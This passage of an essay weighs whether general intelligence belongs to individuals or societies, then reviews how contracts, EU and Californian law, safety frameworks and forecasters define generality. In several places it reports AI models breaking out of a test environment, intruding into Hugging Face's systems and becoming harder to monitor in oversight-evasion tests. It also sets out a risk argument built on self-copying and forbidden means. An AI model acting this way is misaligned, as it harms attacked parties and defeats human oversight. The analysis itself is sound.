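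Results in this field have varied greatly depending on who ran the study. *g versus c*, a review of 14 studies, reports that every attempt by Woolley or her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. The average correlation between members' IQ and the factor was 0.10 in the team's samples and 0.32 in the independent ones.

The choice of tasks may explain much of this. Woolley and colleagues chose tasks that require different kinds of cooperation, while some of their critics gave groups ordinary IQ questions. Rowe and colleagues found that members' average IQ correlated at 0.69 with their group's score on a set of pattern puzzles, which might be expected from such similar tests. A two-factor model fitted their results better than a one-factor model, but they had only 29 groups.

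Results for groups that communicate only by typing also conflict. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, by the original team, reports that a single factor accounted for 41% of the variance in online groups. Another study found no dominant factor in such groups. LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better*, by the researchers who ran that second study, concludes that performance depends more on the task and on how members communicate than on members' intelligence. This conclusion conflicts with Bates and Gupta's view as well as Woolley's.

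A group can also outperform its members without any special ability of its own. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, had 105 pairs of students answer trick questions in arithmetic, first separately and then together. On average, the students got 48% right alone and 70% together. If students' mistakes had been independent, and each pair had always chosen the right answer when either student had it, the pairs would have got about 73%. The students also had a second chance to think about each question when they worked together. The improvement may therefore require little more than recognising a good answer when someone else suggests it.

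Even if Woolley and colleagues are right, a group factor doesn't show that general intelligence belongs to societies rather than individuals. A few strangers working together for an afternoon are not a society, and a group can have a general ability without its members losing theirs. And like *g*, the factor measures how consistently groups differ from one another, not how many kinds of things a group can do.

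### Libraries, markets and agents

Another argument for the social view is that AI models are a way for people to use each other's knowledge. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) call the debate about models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They compare large models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. A library lets a reader learn from strangers, and a market price lets a baker respond to a bad harvest abroad without having heard of it. Similarly, a language model gives its users access to what millions of other people have written.

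This would explain a model's breadth without assuming that the model is generally intelligent. A good library covers medicine, law and cookery, but we don't call it generally intelligent. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, two of the four researchers, go further in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calling it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

The comparison works well for a model that answers a question about tax law, but less well for one that acts. A library doesn't work out how to win an unfamiliar game, as GPT-6 Astra did, or break out of a test environment. Farrell and Shalizi could reply that people set those models' tasks, so the models weren't self-motivated. But something can be both a cultural technology and an agent, just as a schoolteacher passes on other people's discoveries and is also intelligent.

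James Evans, a sociologist who also worked on the 2025 article, has since written about AI agents as members of a society. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that an intelligence explosion is "already here" in people working with AI, in groups of agents that collaborate and copy themselves, and in a "society of thought" inside each reasoning model. Chollet had likewise written that intelligence was already expanding at the level of civilisation, but at a roughly steady pace.

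The society of thought is an odd example for the social view. A reasoning model may well work through a problem by producing something like a debate between several voices. But if all the voices come from one model, a copy of the model has them too, and the ability belongs to the model, as the system view says. The other examples better support the claim that intelligence is social because they involve separate people or agents.

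### A patchwork of specialists

General competence could also appear first in a network of AI systems, none of which is general. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected AI to develop this way, as a growing range of services such as translation, design and planning, some of which would develop new services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related idea, the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", in which agents that each fall short of AGI reach general capability together because they have different skills and access to different tools.

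Suppose a firm wants to buy a competitor. One agent can search legal records, another can value a factory and a third has access to the firm's accounts. None could prepare the purchase alone, but together they might. As on Hutchins's ship, the result would depend on how well they passed information to one another. If a job needs six agents in turn and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, the whole job is done correctly only about 74% of the time, unless the agents catch each other's mistakes.

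A network also needs some way to handle tasks that none of its agents can do. Without one, it has only a long list of skills, like a model that needs an engineer to build a new harness for every task. Drexler's services for developing new services would provide a way to handle such tasks, and much of the network's generality would depend on them.

Single models have so far broadened faster than the hypothesis might suggest. The best models of late 2026 each handle a wide range of desk work without specialist partners, and by the standard of Chen and colleagues, individual models had general intelligence by February of that year. The hypothesis could still be right under a stricter standard, particularly one that includes physical work or months of independent effort.

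If one company ran all the agents in a patchwork, it could copy and test the whole network, so the network would be a system with general abilities, as the system view allows. The social view would be more plausible if the agents had many different owners, and joined and left as traders do in a market. There would then be no fixed collection of software to copy, though the market might still handle almost any task.

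### What someone can still do alone

The main objection to the social view is that needing other people to acquire an ability doesn't mean the ability lies outside the person. Someone who needed a coach and a pool to learn to swim can later swim across a lake alone. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa similarly argued against Clark and Chalmers that something can affect a person's thinking without being part of it.

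The objection is stronger for some abilities than for others. One way to tell which abilities is to ask what a person could still do if stranded alone on an island.

| Ability | What society supplied | What the castaway can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking English | Years of conversation | Nearly all of it |
| Long multiplication | Schooling, written numbers, paper | All of it, with a stick and some sand |
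| Fixing a ship's position near land | Training, charts, instruments, a crew | Explain how it works |
| Running a hospital | Staff, medicines, buildings, money | Almost nothing |

The abilities near the top of the table came from society, but a person can now use them alone, while those near the bottom still depend on other people or their tools. Chollet's claim that most human ability is stored in civilisation therefore fits the work of a hospital much better than it fits conversation.

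In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but probably didn't prepare it in the way that made it safe as a staple food. Burke and Wills died, while King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses such cases to argue that people survive in difficult places mainly by using knowledge passed down to them, rather than by working everything out for themselves.

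This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's example of a human walking on the Moon. Human reasoning works there, as he says, but no astronaut could have reached the Moon or breathed there without equipment made by thousands of other people. His comparison with chimpanzees is stronger. In the late 1940s two psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and she learned to say only about four words. Other chimpanzees later learned many signs, but none learned language as a child does. Since children need a society to acquire language, and chimpanzees don't acquire it even when raised in one, individual brains and culture must both contribute.

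A language model takes much more of its culture with it than a castaway does. A trained model copied onto a computer with no internet connection could still discuss law, medicine and the preparation of nardoo. It learned nearly all of this from people's writing, but the knowledge is now in its parameters. Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 come fairly close to testing a lone model in a new environment, because they have no instructions and the model has nobody to ask. Astra's success at them is evidence of an ability that the model can use without a society around it.

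But the games last for hours at most and follow fixed rules. A harder test would be to leave a model for a year in a place nobody had written about, with a body or instruments for exploring it. The model would have to find out for itself which plants were safe. Since a trained model doesn't change as it works, it would also have to keep records of what it learned and use them well. If it managed this without help, it would have done something Burke and Wills could not.

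## How do contracts, laws and risk assessments decide what counts as general?

Companies, lawmakers and safety teams need a definite test for generality when payments or legal duties depend on it. They have mostly replaced general intelligence with something easier to check, such as profit, the computing power used in training, or success at a particular dangerous task. Some of these substitutes describe the AI system itself, and others describe what happens when people use it.

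### Most economically valuable work

The economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes highly autonomous systems that can do "most economically valuable work" better than people. Like the word-processor account of AGI, this definition ties the concept to paid work, but it leaves open how to measure that work. Suppose an economy consists of 60 clerks who earn $20,000 each and 40 surgeons who earn $100,000 each. A system that outperforms all the clerks and none of the surgeons is better than people at 60% of the work if it is measured by number of workers, but only 23% if it is measured by wages.

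The charter also contains a promise that depends on the definition of AGI. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter's example of "close" is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has described the promise as one way of aligning its incentives with a good outcome. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is close, so outsiders would find it hard to show that the company had broken its promise.

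### The clause in the Microsoft agreement

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. For years, their agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI therefore stood to gain if AGI was declared early, and Microsoft if it was declared late. Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone decided whether AGI had been achieved, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

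The charter's definition was too loose for a contract with so much money at stake. The Decoder, citing the news site The Information, reports that the two companies added a condition that the systems also generate the maximum returns due to early investors, about $100 billion. The wording Willison quotes required only that OpenAI's systems have "the ability to generate" such profits. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

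Profit is an odd test of general intelligence, though it is a reasonable condition for an investor who wants to be repaid before losing any rights. A model's ability to earn money depends on its competitors, so OpenAI's model could lose that ability without changing at all if a rival gave away an equally good one. And a narrow program that was extremely good at placing advertisements might earn $100 billion.

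In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI didn't name the panel's members or specify their criteria in the announcement. The panel would have prevented OpenAI from deciding in its own favour, but its members would still have had to choose among the rival definitions.

Microsoft and OpenAI seem never to have had to decide whether a system met the definition of AGI in their contract. In February 2026 they stated that the definition and the process for confirming that AGI had been achieved were unchanged. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms that no longer depended on either.

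| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models for developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |

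Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI but describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this in September when, according to Siegler, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The April terms still appear to be in force at the end of 2026.

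The companies thus solved their problem by using dates and a cap, which both sides can check. The change also greatly lowered the financial stakes of talking about AGI. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have depended on the panel's answer. When Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", no money depended on whether he was right. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI launched the model without results from one of its own benchmarks for economic work, which would have been among the most relevant evidence under the charter's definition.

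### Why a capable model may change little

In a 2025 essay arguing that AGI is not a milestone, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why any definition of this kind is problematic. People care about AGI because they expect it to transform the economy, but they try to define it by what a system can do. Capability is only weakly linked to economic effects, which also depend on how firms organise work, what the law allows and which other inventions are available. Businesses would therefore learn little about what will happen next from an announcement of AGI defined by capability. Defining AGI as a transformed economy instead would mean that nobody could recognise it until years after the model's release.

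Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and whose effects didn't depend on millions of people learning to use it. Electricity is a closer comparison. At first, many factory owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and gained little. Productivity rose decades later, after they had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor.

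A less capable model can therefore have a larger effect. Suppose one model could do 60% of the work in an insurance office, but privacy rules and old software limit it to a tenth of that, so it does 6% of the work. An older model could do only 30%, but the office uses it for half of that, so it does 15%.

The argument works best for effects that need many people's cooperation. An intruder doesn't need the victim's cooperation. Nobody at Hugging Face had adopted OpenAI's models when those models broke into its systems in July 2026. An AI company that uses its own models for research also faces fewer obstacles than an insurer, since it controls the computers and employs people who know the models well. Particular capabilities may therefore matter soon after they appear, at least in computer security and AI research, even if no milestone called AGI exists.

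Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish between a model's capabilities and the effects of those capabilities. This distinction suggests that the charter's phrase "economically valuable work" combines two things that people should measure separately, but it doesn't count against the system view.

### "Significant generality" in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models" without using the term AGI. Under the Act, a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This holds "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A company that sells a large language model only as a legal research assistant must therefore still follow the rules if the model could also write poems and debug code.

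This is close to the system view, because the Act treats generality as a feature of the model and not of its advertised purpose. However, the definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If a company releases one copy of a model and keeps an identical copy in the laboratory, only the released copy may count as a general-purpose AI model in law. The exclusion limits who has legal duties and does not imply that a model gains new abilities when it is released.

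The Act doesn't specify how much generality is "significant". In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested treating a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers can estimate the number of calculations as six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments takes about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, which is above the threshold, while training one with 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion fragments takes about 1.2 × 10²², which is below it.

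Computing power is an input to a model, so it doesn't measure what the model can do or what effects it has. Wasting half of it doesn't make a model broader, and a better training method can produce the same breadth with less computing power. The Commission therefore treats the figure only as a first indication and decides difficult cases by the breadth of tasks a model can do. In one example in its guidelines, a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations can only transcribe speech, and the Commission doesn't consider it general-purpose because its range of tasks is too narrow.

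A hundred times more computing power, 10²⁵ calculations, puts a model in a stricter class. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" and requires its provider to assess and reduce the dangers. The Commission can also put a model in this class for other reasons, including its reach. A model is presumed to have a large effect on the European market once at least 10,000 registered businesses there have access to it. Wider access can therefore help move a model into the stricter class even if the model itself hasn't changed.

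Other parts of the Act depend on use. An AI system that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses people for loans is generally "high-risk", whatever kind of model it contains. A small program trained only to rank CVs can therefore be high-risk, while a very general model has no high-risk duties when it is used to suggest recipes. European lawmakers combined the system view and the context view by basing some duties on what a model can do and others on how people use it.

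### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, also does not use the term AGI. It defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Among companies that train frontier models, those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and amended in 2026, is much the same.

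The European and Californian definitions could give different results for a model that turned out broader than its makers intended. Suppose a company trained a model solely to predict chemical reactions and found that it could also write essays and plan journeys. The European definition depends only on what the model can do, but under the Californian one, the company could argue that it had not designed the model for generality.

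The revenue limit is unrelated to generality. If a start-up and a large company trained identical models, California would place heavier duties on the large company. This makes sense because lawmakers have to consider who can afford to comply, but it means that the list of large frontier developers doesn't show who has the most general AI.

California's lawmakers defined catastrophic risk separately from the model. In their law, it is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of several listed events, such as a model giving expert-level help with making a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

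### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies use similar lists in their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do when a model becomes able to cause a particular kind of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes separate assessments for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research.

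A model can have different ratings in different areas. According to the passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models in that release are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High for self-improvement. OpenAI doesn't combine the ratings into an overall level of intelligence. A combined level would be less useful, because someone deciding whether to restrict a model's answers about viruses needs to know its biology rating, whatever its cybersecurity rating is.

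GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this rating means the model can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI settles the question about setups that caused so much trouble with the puzzle games by rating what the model could do in a favourable one. This is sensible for safety, because an attacker will also look for the setup that works best.

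The Critical rating, which OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026, changed what customers could do with the model. OpenAI had already slowed the release to do more safety testing, Axios reports, and it kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. It made the public version refuse requests for working demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw. Brockman's remark about the AGI era, two days after the announcement, did not change what customers could do.

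### What forecasters try to predict

Forecasters need a definition they can later check their predictions against. One well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus is when the first general AI will appear. To count, a single system must pass four tests. It must pass for human in a two-hour conversation with expert questioners, assemble a detailed model car from the instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems. The system must also be "unified" enough to, for example, report on its progress while it builds the car. This condition rules out a bundle of four separate programs that each pass one test.

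Small changes in wording can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The researchers were asked to consider only what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap. AI has advanced so much since then that the dates are obsolete, but the gap is still a reason to be wary of forecasts about anything as broad as AGI.

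Some forecasters now prefer narrower milestones that they think will have large consequences. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, uses a series of them. A "superhuman coder" can do the programming work of an AI company's best engineer, but faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. A "superhuman AI researcher" can do the best human AI researcher's whole job, including choosing which experiments to run, with the same advantages in speed and cost.

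The forecasters separate these abilities from their effect, which they call the progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that researchers with AI make as much progress in one month as they would in five without it. The scenario's estimates are about 5 for the superhuman coder and 25 for the superhuman researcher. Even if the milestones arrive when predicted, those estimates could be much too high if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, as Chollet's argument about bottlenecks suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan would say that the same gap between ability and effect exists throughout the economy.

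### Does the case for AI risk need the concept?

People who worry about AI often say that AGI could escape human control. If the term "AGI" refers to nothing, as Vallor claims, or AGI is an illusion, as Mueller claims, the worry may seem to be about nothing too. One way to check is to restate the argument for the worry without the concept of AGI.

1. An AI system can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without step-by-step guidance.
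2. It can copy itself to computers that its developers don't control, and keep the copies running.
3. It sometimes pursues a task by means that its developers have forbidden, and they don't always notice in time.
4. Defenders can't find and stop all the copies before they do serious damage.

If all four are true of one system, that system could do serious damage that its developers cannot prevent. None of the premises involves general intelligence, so the conclusion would still follow if the system were useless at music and fell far short of an educated adult on the ten-area test. Vallor could accept every step, and the restated argument also specifies what the machine does, which is the question she prefers to ask.

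The argument may still be wrong, but critics would have to dispute its premises. OpenAI's rating of Astra supports the first premise. It doesn't establish the second, which also requires the system to find computers and keep them available. The evidence on the third is mixed. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, but Astra stayed within its authorised target in a later test based on that incident. According to Axios, OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor in tests of whether it can evade oversight and called the decline in monitorability serious, but said the model still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

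The second and fourth premises also depend on conditions outside the model. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability from power, and argue that people can limit an AI system's power by controlling what it can access, however capable it is. This objection to the restated argument is equally serious whether or not general intelligence is real.

Some other risk arguments do depend on generality, at least in the sense of breadth. One is the prediction that AI will cause permanent mass unemployment. Togelius's objection implies that this would require machines that can learn new work about as fast as people invent it. The argument that safety teams will overlook dangers that aren't on their lists also depends on breadth, because a model that can do many things its developers never tested is more likely to have a harmful ability that nobody thought to look for.

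The restated argument's premises are also more likely to be true of the same system if abilities tend to occur together. Suppose a disaster requires three abilities, each found in half of next year's models. One model in eight will have all three if the abilities are unrelated, but half will if they always occur together. The strong correlations between benchmark scores suggest that the true figure could be well above one in eight, although benchmarks mostly test harmless skills. A safety team can therefore do without the word "AGI", but finding one dangerous ability in a model gives it a reason to test for the others sooner.
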